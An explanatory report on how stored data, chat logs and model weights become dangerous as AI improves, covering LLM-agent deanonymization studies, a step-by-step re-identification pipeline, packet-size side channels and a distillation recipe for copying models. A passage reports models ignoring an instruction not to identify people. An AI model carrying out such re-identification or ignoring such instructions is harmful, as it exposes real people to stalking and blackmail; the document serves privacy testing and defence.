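# Stored data, model weights and research that become dangerous as AI improves

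## How a harmless asset becomes dangerous later

Retrospective risk is the risk that an asset copied today enables harm later, when a new capability makes it exploitable. A thief who steals an encrypted archive cannot read it at first, but can keep it and read it if somebody works out how to break the encryption, perhaps decades after the theft. Anonymised personal data, stored conversations with AI systems, stolen AI models, source code and unpublished research can all become dangerous in a similar way.

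The idea that a harmless asset can become dangerous later comes partly from espionage. *The Venona Story*, a short history from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes how the US Army began accumulating encrypted Soviet telegrams in 1939 without studying them. Analysts started work in February 1943 and found a weakness in the cipher of the trade messages that October. The linguist Meredith Gardner began to read parts of KGB messages only in the summer of 1946. That December he broke into a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. The senders could do nothing about telegrams the Americans already held. The decrypted texts helped expose the spy Klaus Fuchs, among others, and the work ran until 1980, when the NSA closed it partly because the material had grown too old. Collecting encrypted data and storing it until somebody can read it is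 now called "harvest now, decrypt later".

The idea's other source is privacy law. In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2009), Paul Ohm argued that anonymity weakens as information about people accumulates elsewhere, even if no encryption is broken.

### Models, agents and weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It adds that piece and repeats the step to produce answers, summaries or computer code. Developers train the model on a very large body of text instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the predictions. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight.

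An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, used a simple agent with fixed model weights. The model writes a web search query, ordinary software runs the search and returns the results as text, and the model then either searches again or answers, with a limit of ten searches.

### Three conditions and four cases

Retrospective risk arises only when three conditions hold at once: a copy survives outside the holder's control, a capability arrives that can exploit it, and the content still matters. Four ordinary assets illustrate how much each condition matters.

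Using a stolen password takes no skill, but it stops opening the account once the owner changes it. ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity workers, observes that most data has a limited shelf life: payment cards expire three to five years after issue, and a well-run organisation replaces its passwords within months. But a stolen password can still open other accounts where its owner reused it. In 2023 an attacker got into accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe by trying logins that thieves had taken in earlier, unrelated breaches. The attacker reached the personal information of 155,592 UK residents, according to the ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025), a notice from the UK's data protection regulator. Customers who had changed their password at the site that first lost it could still have been exposed if they used the same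 one at 23andMe.

A genome, by contrast, can't be reissued, and its contents stay sensitive for at least a lifetime. *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* points out that a leak can also affect descendants, because people pass part of their genome to their children. Re-identification, which means working out which real person a supposedly anonymous record is about, is already possible in some cases. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes a 2018 study in which researchers took an anonymous research participant's genetic data, found relatives of hers in the genealogy database GEDmatch, and worked out her surname.

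Last year's model weights are the hardest of the four to judge. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and a thief gains little from weights that are less capable than a free download. But the same weights can also become more capable when the model is given new tools. Wen and Li gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 a set of 822 invented interviews, each built from public facts about a real person, and asked it to name the person. Without web search, the model gave a high-confidence name for 12.3% of the interviews. With search and the same weights, it did so for 39.4%, and its confident answers were about as accurate as before. The subjects had all publicised themselves on Reddit, so the percentages probably overstate what would happen to more private people, and the difference between the two runs is more informative. Anyone who holds the weights can also add abilities through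 fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of new data. The danger of old weights therefore depends on whether, with current tools, they can still do something that freely available models cannot.

An old forum post written under a pseudonym can also become dangerous. Copies of public posts spread into archives and scraped collections that neither the author nor the forum controls. For years, the author was protected mainly by the hours an investigator might need to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempts this for between $1 and $4 a profile. A complaint about a former employer may no longer matter after ten years, but a description of an illness or a violent partner still may. Even a dull post can matter, because it may help to identify the account's owner and link them to everything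 else they posted from it.

### Three ways capability grows

A capability can arrive in three ways. A task can become possible, it can become cheap enough to do to everyone, or it can become possible because somebody can combine the old data with new outside data. These overlap, but each has its own warning signs.

Encryption is the clearest example of a task becoming possible. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would find them far faster on a quantum computer, which did not yet exist. ISC2 traces the estimates since then of how large a quantum computer would need to be. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) running for about eight hours. Gidney later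 lowered the estimate to under a million, and some claims put it at around 100,000. IBM's Condor processor has 1,121. The holder of an archive can compare the shrinking gap between the qubits required and the qubits available with the number of years the archive must stay secret. But public estimates may not give warning. The army analyst who found the weakness in the Soviet trade cipher in 1943 worked in a secret programme, and the US government first released translations from it to the public in 1995.

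Falling cost is easier to foresee, because somebody is usually already doing the task by hand to a few valuable targets. Lermen and colleagues stress that their agents rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but the agents do the work for less money. At their figures, working through a forum with 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, a modest budget for a company or a government. This suggests that what a determined expert could get out of a stored record in a week is a practical forecast of what software will eventually get out of every record in the collection. It is hard to separate attacks that became cheaper from attacks that became possible, though. Lermen and colleagues also write that many of their attacks were not feasible before, because older matching methods needed neat tables and could not work on loose text.

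New outside data is the easiest change to miss, because the holder's file stays the same and no machine has to improve. Ohm illustrates this with two small tables. One lists hospital complaints without names but with each patient's birth date, sex and postal code. The other, from a different source, lists names, the same three fields, and whether each person smokes. Someone with both tables can match the rows on the shared fields and learn that the man born on 23 October 1964 who came in short of breath is Forest, a smoker, which they couldn't learn from either table alone.

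Ohm argues that every successful match adds to the attacker's stock of outside information and so helps to unlock the next dataset. Ohm calls this the accretion problem. Even trivial information helps by ruling out possibilities, as in the game of Twenty Questions. A link between a person and a list of film ratings may look harmless, but if the person uses the same username elsewhere, it can lead to their account on a support forum for victims of abuse. Such links could eventually expose what Ohm calls the "database of ruin", the facts scattered across other people's files that an enemy could use for blackmail, discrimination or theft. Ohm thinks such a fact exists for almost everyone in the developed world, but offers no measurement of this, and says it is hard to predict whether the exposure will take months, years or decades.

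Critics objected at the time that Ohm had generalised from badly anonymised datasets. One reply was that the organisations concerned, including Netflix and AOL, were sophisticated and had thought about privacy. Another, which matters more for retrospective risk, was that even if every data holder learned to anonymise perfectly, this would not protect the data they had already shared.

A harder disagreement is about how much outside information to assume an attacker has. Ohm wants regulators to assume that the attacker can find whatever piece is needed. A 2025 review from Vanderbilt University, *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, warns that estimates which assume a very well-informed attacker probably overstate real-world risk, and that overestimates lead custodians to strip useful detail from research data unnecessarily. The two positions partly concern different times. The review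 is right about a typical attacker now, but a surviving copy can be combined with outside data from every later year. For data as durable as a genome, Ohm's assumption looks safer for those later years.

The warning signs for this third process appear in other people's databases. For genomes, there is a rough threshold. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* cites an estimate that a genealogy database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer match for nearly everyone in that population. A research participant can therefore become identifiable because distant relatives they have never met added their DNA to a genealogy database.

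### Why deleting the original does not help

Deleting a file, encrypting it again with a stronger method or anonymising it more carefully does not affect copies that other people already have. Netflix released its customers' film ratings for a public competition and took the data down after the competition ended. By then, Ohm notes, people had downloaded it hundreds of times, and anyone with a copy could repeat the matching that researchers had done.

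Deletion still prevents later thefts, so it is worth doing early. Once a copy has been stolen, the holder can do little except try to make its contents useless. A bank can cancel a card and a user can change a password, but nobody can cancel or replace a genome or a medical history.

### Why a quiet breach proves little

Data holders often take comfort when nothing seems to have happened after a breach. In 2007, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked for evidence of identity theft from the 24 largest breaches that news media had reported between January 2000 and June 2005. It found none for 18 of them. Three had apparently led to fraud on existing accounts and one to new accounts in victims' names. GAO could not tell whether the remaining two had led to identity theft.

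GAO cautioned against assuming that the 18 breaches were harmless. In about 65% of the identity theft complaints that the Federal Trade Commission received over an eleven-month period, the victim did not know or did not report how the thief had obtained the information, so most cases cannot be traced to a breach. Law enforcement officials added that thieves may hold stolen data for a year or more before using it. GAO was also looking for only one kind of harm. A search for fraudulent loans would not have found an encrypted file in storage or an anonymous record that had not yet been matched to a person.

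Breaches at the US government's personnel office in 2015 affected about 22 million people. GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) reports that by September 2018, roughly 61 of them had received payouts from the identity theft insurance provided to victims. That count would also miss any use of the records by foreign states for espionage, which does not produce an insurance claim.

A lack of known incidents sometimes means only that nobody has looked properly. 23andMe received a claim in August 2023 that someone had stolen data on more than 10 million users, and dismissed it as a hoax. The ICO found that the company began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the stolen data advertised for sale on Reddit.

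In some of the breaches GAO examined, investigators could establish with high certainty that no outsider had accessed the data. This is reassuring because it is evidence that no copy exists, and without a copy the breach poses no later risk. An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence, because someone may hold a copy they have not yet misused.

### The order of work

Someone responsible for such assets first judges who might already have a copy of each one, which of the three kinds of growth could make it exploitable, and how long its content will matter. They use those answers to set a retention period, which is how long the organisation keeps the asset before deleting it. The next step is deletion, which has to include backups and duplicates as well as the main file. The organisation can then concentrate on protecting what is left. The last step is responding to copies that have already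 leaked, but after a known theft this can't wait for the other steps, because changing a password or key is only worthwhile before somebody uses it.

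## Testing whether anonymised personal data will stay anonymous

Anonymised data is data about people from which the holder has removed names and other details so that nobody can tell whom each record describes. The holder can test this by attacking a sample of the records with current tools and counting how many people the attack identifies. A single test covers only the tools available at the time, and copies of the data may still exist several generations of tools later. The test therefore has to be strong enough to find existing weaknesses, and the holder has to be able to repeat it as tools improve.

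Precision and recall measure how well an attack works. Precision is the share of the attacker's identifications that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker identifies correctly. An attacker who names only the surest cases gets higher precision and lower recall. High precision is dangerous even when recall is modest, because the attacker can act on the list without checking each name by hand.

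### How the attack works

Lermen and colleagues tested two attacks, and their best-known numbers come from different experiments. The simpler attack used the web-search agent that costs $1 to $4 a profile. The researchers gave it summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, with names, usernames and links removed, and asked it to identify each person. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn page from their forum profile, so the researchers knew the right answers. The agent gave a name for 251 of the 338 and was right about 226, a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%.

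This shows that ready-made tools can carry out the whole attack, but the agent is hard to study. Some of its success may come from the search engine, which the researchers couldn't inspect, and it produces a single pair of precision and recall figures, with no way to trade one for the other. So they built another attack from four separate steps. In this one, the attacker starts with a known person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. The researchers tried this for 987 profiles.

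1. Extract: a language model condenses each account's posts into a short biography, and does the same for the LinkedIn profile.
2. Search: software turns every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these lists is fast, so the software can pick the 100 closest accounts out of 89,000.
3. Reason: a cheap language model picks the likeliest of the 100 accounts, or none. A more capable model then examines that one pair closely.
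4. Calibrate: the more capable model gives the match a confidence score, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off gives higher precision and lower recall.

At 99% precision, this attack found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, modelled on the matching of Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. For that method, the researchers reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. The new attack's extract and search steps alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning step. Letting the checking model reason for longer raised the share of profiles matched from 36.0% to 45.1%, with no change to the data or the model.

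The 0.1% and 45.1% figures come from two methods compared at the same point in time, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. It also overstates the new method's advantage, because the older method was designed for tables of ratings. For a fairer comparison, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two halves, gave both methods the same film ratings extracted from the posts, and tested how well each method could match the halves. At 99% precision, recall was 0% for the older method and only 2.8% for the new one. The result depended heavily on how much each person had written. At 90% precision, the new method matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

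A real attack is harder than a test partly because there are more candidate accounts to search. At 90% precision, recall on Hacker News fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Extrapolating that trend to a million accounts gives a recall of about 45%.

The other is that a real attacker often looks for somebody who isn't there. Every one of the 987 LinkedIn users did have an account in the pool. When most targets have no match, each search is another chance to accuse the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula:

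precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the attacker matches correctly, and F is the share whom the attacker matches to somebody else. G is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Suppose T is 50% and F and G are both 1%. Precision is 98% if every target has a match, but falls to 33% if only one target in 100 does, even though the attack is just as good. An attacker can compensate with a stricter cut-off. In another Reddit experiment, the researchers calculated that their attack would still find about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, if only one target in 10,000 had one.

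Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may leave more clues in their posts. The researchers accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. If the web agent had correctly identified only 50 of the 338 people and been wrong about the same 25, its precision would have been 67% instead of 90%. This bias is hard to avoid because researchers can only score an attack on people whose identities they already know.

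### One set of interviews, attacked four times

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they used AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. Anthropic redacted some details before publishing the transcripts. Being named could harm some participants, because they criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow.

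*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) focused on the scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. A language model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in every match. Seven transcripts received the highest rating. Li compared them with the publications and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

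The seventh case shows how a transcript can become identifiable later. The project the scientist described was probably still under review at the time, so the agent could not find it. The agent found earlier papers with many of the same authors and a similar line of research. Li thinks a match is still probable, especially once the project's paper is published.

One day after the release, Li suggested that Anthropic take down the dataset and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page but taken no other action.

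In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues ran their web agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. The team accepted nine and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted parts of those people's academic records.

In October, Wen and Li reported on all 1,250 transcripts. Their first pass produced confident answers for 124 of them, of which 61 named an individual, 60 pointed only to Anthropic's dataset and three pointed to a business. Because an agent writes different search queries each time, Wen and Li repeated the attack up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. They also tried an indirect attack that asked only for public works matching the interviewee's descriptions, not for a name. Together, the two attacks produced 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of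 the transcripts. The indirect attack found 27 of the 43, so a model that refuses to name people can still help to identify them.

These results don't form a trend. The number of matches rose from 6 to 9 to 43, but the match rate went from 25% to 27% to 3.4%. The first two studies targeted scientists who had described their own research, often in terms specific enough to search for. Wen and Li included a thousand ordinary workers, many of whom have no publications. The studies also used different models and different rules for accepting a match, and Wen and Li ran their direct attack on a small, cheap model. Nobody could check the matches against a list of participants.

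The count depends heavily on what qualifies as re-identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports 53 re-identifiable transcripts among the same 1,250 because it includes cases where the evidence pointed only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. The four studies also aren't fully independent, since Tianshi Li took part in three of them. They show that several people in the dataset were probably identifiable within weeks of its release, but they can't show that the remaining participants are safe or how quickly the risk is growing.

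### Why removing names is not enough

To measure defences, researchers need transcripts with known answers, so Wen and Li returned to AgentDoxx, their set of 822 invented interviews. They took 143 transcripts that at least one of twelve model set-ups had already identified, applied six defences and ran the attacks again. The identification rate before any defence is high because they chose transcripts already known to be identifiable.

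| Defence | Average share of the 143 transcripts identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and other named entities | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing the text | 45.9% |
| Paraphrasing only the passages that a trained model flagged as identifying | 48.4% |
| Removing the flagged passages | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

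The usual way to anonymise text before release is masking, in which software finds and covers names, places and similar items. Masking does little here because ordinary phrases carry most of the identifying information. A job description, a project and a span of years may together fit only one person. Averages across models also overstate how well masking works, because an attacker can choose the best model. After masking, at least one model still identified the subject of 85.3% of the transcripts.

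Adding false details worked better, but at least one model still succeeded on 99 of the 143 transcripts. Several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the candidate who fitted everything else. The false details may also make the data useless for research.

The instruction not to identify anyone had the lowest average, but it offers the least protection for data that has already leaked, because an attacker with a copy can leave the instruction out. Even when Wen and Li included it, some models ignored it, and the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results.

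Cutting off an attacker's web access would not solve the problem, because three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 subjects without search, using only what they had learned in training. Still, attackers seem to have the most to gain from improvements in search. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the right person in its search results for only 53% of the transcripts. Better search engines, or more public pages about the subjects, could therefore raise the success rate even if the models' reasoning did not improve.

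Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right person appeared in the results but the model chose somebody else, it named a specific innocent person about 82% of the time, so a defence that misleads attackers may only shift the harm to a stranger.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in real interviews. After masking, between 26 and 40 of their 53 re-identifiable transcripts remained identifiable, depending on the attacking model. Their own defence uses an agent with web search to list the details that could identify the speaker. A language model then masks and rewrites only those passages, and the software selects the version that leaks least. This left between zero and seven of the 53 transcripts identifiable.

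By Li and colleagues' measure, their method kept 72% to 76% of the information an analyst would want from the transcripts, compared with about 96% for masking. They also tested rewriting with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person's data. At the strictest setting, nobody could be identified, but none of the useful information remained. They tested three attacking models and do not claim that their method would work against later ones.

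### Photographs, voices and embeddings

Holders of photographs should test how closely a model can estimate where each one was taken, as well as whether it can recognise a face. Even without a caption or GPS coordinates, current models can often estimate the location from buildings, plants and road markings. A collection of holiday pictures can therefore become a record of people's movements.

Software can now imitate a speaker from a short voice sample, so a criminal could use an old archive of customer calls to impersonate the callers. Removing names from the recordings doesn't prevent this if the criminal can work out who is speaking. A test that only counts how many speakers can be identified would miss this danger.

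Companies store embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text, to make documents searchable. Researchers have trained models that reconstruct much of the original text from its embedding. Companies may protect embeddings less carefully than the documents because the numbers look meaningless. Unless a test shows that the text can't be recovered, it is safer to give a stored embedding the same protection as the text it came from.

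### What European regulators would require

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. A holder who wrongly classifies data as anonymous may therefore publish it or keep it indefinitely without the safeguards the law requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has drafted new guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. Under *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone in it is insignificant, given the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

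An assessor checks whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific about them from it. Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, and a failure calls for further analysis. The draft deals with the passage of time in three places:

- Under paragraph 29(e), the assessor considers the technology available at the time and reasonably foreseeable developments.
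- In paragraph 35, the EDPB states that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time. If it stops being insignificant, the data counts as personal again and the holder becomes accountable for how it uses the data. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment.
- In paragraph 88, the EDPB recommends safety margins for assessments that depend on what particular people can do, because a data leak could suddenly give them new information to match against.

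The draft also requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every individual in the dataset, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Wen and Li matched 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews. If even a few of those matches are right, the collection as a whole is not anonymous by the draft's standard.

One of the EDPB's examples limits this rule. Someone uses a staff dataset to estimate everyone's salary and gets one right, but cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack, because the attacker can't act on it with confidence. A well-calibrated language model removes that protection, because its confidence scores show which guesses are likely to be right. In AgentDoxx, keeping only the confident answers raised the precision of the six strongest set-ups from 18–45% to 89–97%.

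The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification. It also warns assessors against assuming that nobody would bother to try, since motives are hard to establish and may change. This matters especially for old data, because nobody can predict who will hold a copy in twenty years. However, the draft doesn't require holders to reassess datasets they judged anonymous under the previous advice, from 2014, although the EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice.

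According to the EDPB, the consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026. No final version appears to have followed yet. Another consultation, on how the GDPR fits with the EU's Digital Services Act, gives a rough idea of the timetable. It closed on 31 October 2025, and the report on it, EDPB (2026), came out in September 2026. At that pace, holders would be working from a draft for most of 2027.

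### When a failed attack proves little

If a test identifies nobody, the data may be well protected or the attack may have been too weak. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in their reply to the EDPB's consultation and develop it in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. They point out that the EDPB asks holders to document their testing but doesn't explain how to design a test or how far to trust its result. Laboratories that measure blood samples have to show what their instruments can detect, and the researchers want the same requirement for re-identification tests.

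They ask for the test's detection limit, bias and uncertainty. The detection limit is the smallest problem the test would have detected. Bias is systematic error, which can arise when the tested records are more typical than those of the people most at risk. Uncertainty is the range within which the true result probably lies. Testers find all three by trying the method on cases where they already know the answer, such as data in which they have planted a weakness of known size.

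Brännvall and colleagues give an example of a test's detection limit. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in every thousand. In a dataset of 1,000 records, the tester expects one flag by chance, and two or three would not look unusual. The test could therefore miss a real problem affecting several people, and under the EDPB's standard that problem would be enough to make the whole dataset personal data.

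Testing on a small sample can also miss real risk. If an attack fails on all 100 people in a random sample, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, or about 300 identifiable people in a dataset of 10,000. This limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack could exceed it.

The objection is more serious when the holder cannot take the data back. The EDPB's main remedy for advances in technology is to reassess periodically, which helps if the holder can still restrict access or delete the data. Brännvall and colleagues ask what a holder should do about foreseeable attacks when a release is irrevocable, as with an open dataset or the weights of a model trained on personal data. They leave the legal question open but, as a technical measure, suggest testing against a stronger attacker than the holder expects. Such tests would cover an attacker with more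 information or computing power, but perhaps not one with a new method.

A formal guarantee such as differential privacy avoids that weakness because it holds whatever the attacker does, but it makes the released data less precise. For detailed text, the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision may be too great. A holder who can't accept that loss can let researchers work on the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled system where everything is reviewed before it leaves. A holder who publishes the text in full accepts a risk that no current test can measure.

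### Repeating the test as models improve

No standard yet prescribes a test whose results can be compared from year to year, but published studies contain most of what a data holder needs to build one.

1. Choose the test records and keep them the same. Some should be a random sample, and others should describe the people most likely to be exposed. In AgentDoxx, the attacks correctly and confidently named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors, so a single average can hide the people at greatest risk. The holder needs a list of the true identities to score the results, and that list needs strong protection. A holder who has to delete it can use invented records instead, as Wen and Li did. Invented records or volunteers are also safer because a web agent sends details from each record to outside companies.

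2. Add records with known outcomes. A few should be easy to identify, so that the tester notices if the attack isn't working. Others should describe people who don't exist, so that any name the attack returns is wrong. These records show how small a problem the test can detect and how often it accuses the wrong person.

3. Write down the whole attack before running it, including the model and its version, the prompts, the number of searches and what counts as a match. Block web pages that would give the answer away. Wen and Li removed all results from the Reddit forum where they had found their subjects, and a holder should also block copies of the dataset itself.

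4. Run the attack several times on each record. A rule such as Wen and Li's three matches out of four filters out lucky guesses, and the holder should keep the same rule in later years.

5. Report recall at a fixed precision, with its margin of error and a separate figure for the most exposed group. Suppose that an attack identifies 10 people out of 200 one year and 16 the next. The true rate in the first year could lie anywhere from about 3% to 9%, so the rise from 5% to 8% may be chance. Because the records are the same, the tester can also look at individual cases. Six new identifications and no losses are better evidence of a real change than eleven new ones and five losses.

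6. Change one thing at a time. At each repeat, run the original attack with the original model, then the same attack with a current model, and finally the best attack now available. The original model should be open-weight, because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts. If the original model identifies more people than before, the likely cause is new information on the web or better search. If only the newer model does, the models have improved. The best available attack shows what a capable attacker could do today.

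7. Test a stronger attacker than exists now. One way is to give the model a shortlist of people that always includes the right one, which imitates a much better search engine. Wen and Li's results suggest that finding the right page is the hardest part, so a large gap between the shortlist result and the ordinary one is a warning that the data could become identifiable soon. This is a rough forecast, and it can't anticipate an entirely new kind of attack.

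8. Decide in advance when to repeat the test and what to do about a bad result. A yearly repeat is reasonable, with extra ones after a major model release, a newly published attack or a leak of data about the same people. The holder should also set the level at which it will stop sharing the data, treat it as personal again or delete it.

The sixth step matters because models differ in more than their age. Using web search on the 143 AgentDoxx transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the subjects and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1%. The older model is small and doesn't reason before answering, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of time. The newer model still identified 86.0% with its reasoning switched off. Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx so that researchers can rerun it as models change, but they keep the transcripts private to prevent misuse and are building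 a hosted service for outside researchers.

Lermen and colleagues expect future models to perform better at lower cost, so a holder who plans to publish data should treat a borderline test result as a failure. If a test next year gives a worse result, the holder can still restrict or delete unpublished data, but once the data is public, the holder can only warn the people at risk.

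## Judging what stored AI conversations could be used for

An interaction log is a stored record of what users and an AI system said or did. Anthropic's interview participants had at least agreed to publication, but most chatbot users don't expect a stranger to read their conversations. Anyone with a copy of the log can search it for facts about the users or train a new model on it to copy the abilities of the AI system that wrote the answers.

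### What a log holds besides the typed text

People reveal personal details even in impersonal requests. Researchers who examined real ChatGPT conversations in 2024 found such details in 48% of requests for translation and 16% of requests to edit code. A model can also infer details the user never stated. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich asked language models to guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Someone could plausibly later use years of a person's chats to detect an illness or money trouble before that person has told anyone, but this is still a projection.

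An uploaded file can be more sensitive than the question that came with it, and it may describe people who have never used the chatbot. Current models can read a scanned contract, but a stronger model might also combine facts from many users' files. If ten employees each upload a document about one part of a planned takeover, the documents together may reveal the plan. Nobody at the company that stores them has time to look for such connections today.

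Users also paste passwords and access keys into chats, often while asking for help with a program. A better model adds little to what a thief can already do with these, though it may work out which system an unlabelled password opens.

When the AI system is an agent, the log also contains its tool calls (the requests it sends to other software) and their results. For a company, these can include file names, database queries and the addresses of internal systems. One session reveals little, but a stronger model could combine thousands of them into a map of the company's network and use it to plan a break-in. This use is only projected, but US officials say new agents are already being trained on such records.

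Simple statistics can reveal a user's time zone and working pattern from a few weeks of message times. Somebody with records from another service could look for the same pattern there and link the accounts. Doing this for everyone in a large log would take more outside data than most holders have.

Finally, many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can contain guesses about the user that appear nowhere else in the conversation. Providers often withhold it. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), a blog post from a software company, complains that customers now receive the reasoning only as encrypted data that they can't open. Some summaries of long conversations and some instructions that agents send to each other are encrypted in the same way. Customers who archive their sessions may therefore be storing material they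 have never been able to read.

### What recorded traffic gives away

An internet provider or an intelligence agency can record a conversation without obtaining the log. Encryption hides the words sent between the user and the chatbot, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Because chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, the packet sizes roughly follow the lengths of the words.

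In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess the text from these sizes. It accurately reconstructed 29% of the AI assistants' answers and inferred the topic of 55%. A year later, Microsoft researchers tested 28 models with an attack they named Whisper Leak, which looks for conversations on one chosen topic, such as money laundering. They simulated a network with one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For many of the models, the attack found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

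Several providers have since disguised their packet sizes, which protects new conversations but not those already recorded. Microsoft's attack improved with more training examples, so a later attacker may learn more from an old recording. Recovering the full text of every conversation would still require breaking the encryption.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A company that wants to copy a competitor's model works in roughly this order:

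1. It writes prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty code, in thousands of variations.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It filters out bad answers. For code, software can run each repaired program and keep only the answers that work.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answer to each prompt, one piece of text at a time.
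5. It tests the student, finds what it still does badly, and writes more prompts.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number known as the loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's next piece of text, and N is the number of pieces in the answer. The student computes p, the probability of that piece given everything before it. A piece with a p of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum, but only about 0.7 if training raises p to 50%.

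The calculation uses only text, so the student's developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. It also doesn't matter who asked the questions. A stolen log of prompts and answers can therefore replace the first two steps.

A single answer that repairs a bug teaches the student model little beyond that bug. From many thousands of varied examples, the student learns what the repairs have in common and begins to repair bugs it has never seen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available for training.

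Reasoning traces are especially valuable because they also contain the approaches that the teacher model tried and abandoned. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with coding and defensive security tasks, in which student models trained on the exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

An old log can become more or less useful for training a student model. A later student may learn more from the same examples, but once free models surpass the teacher, its ordinary answers will be of little use. Material with no public equivalent, such as experts' corrections or records of an agent working inside a company, is most likely to stay valuable. This too is a projection, since the known campaigns mostly targeted recent models.

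### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that this campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

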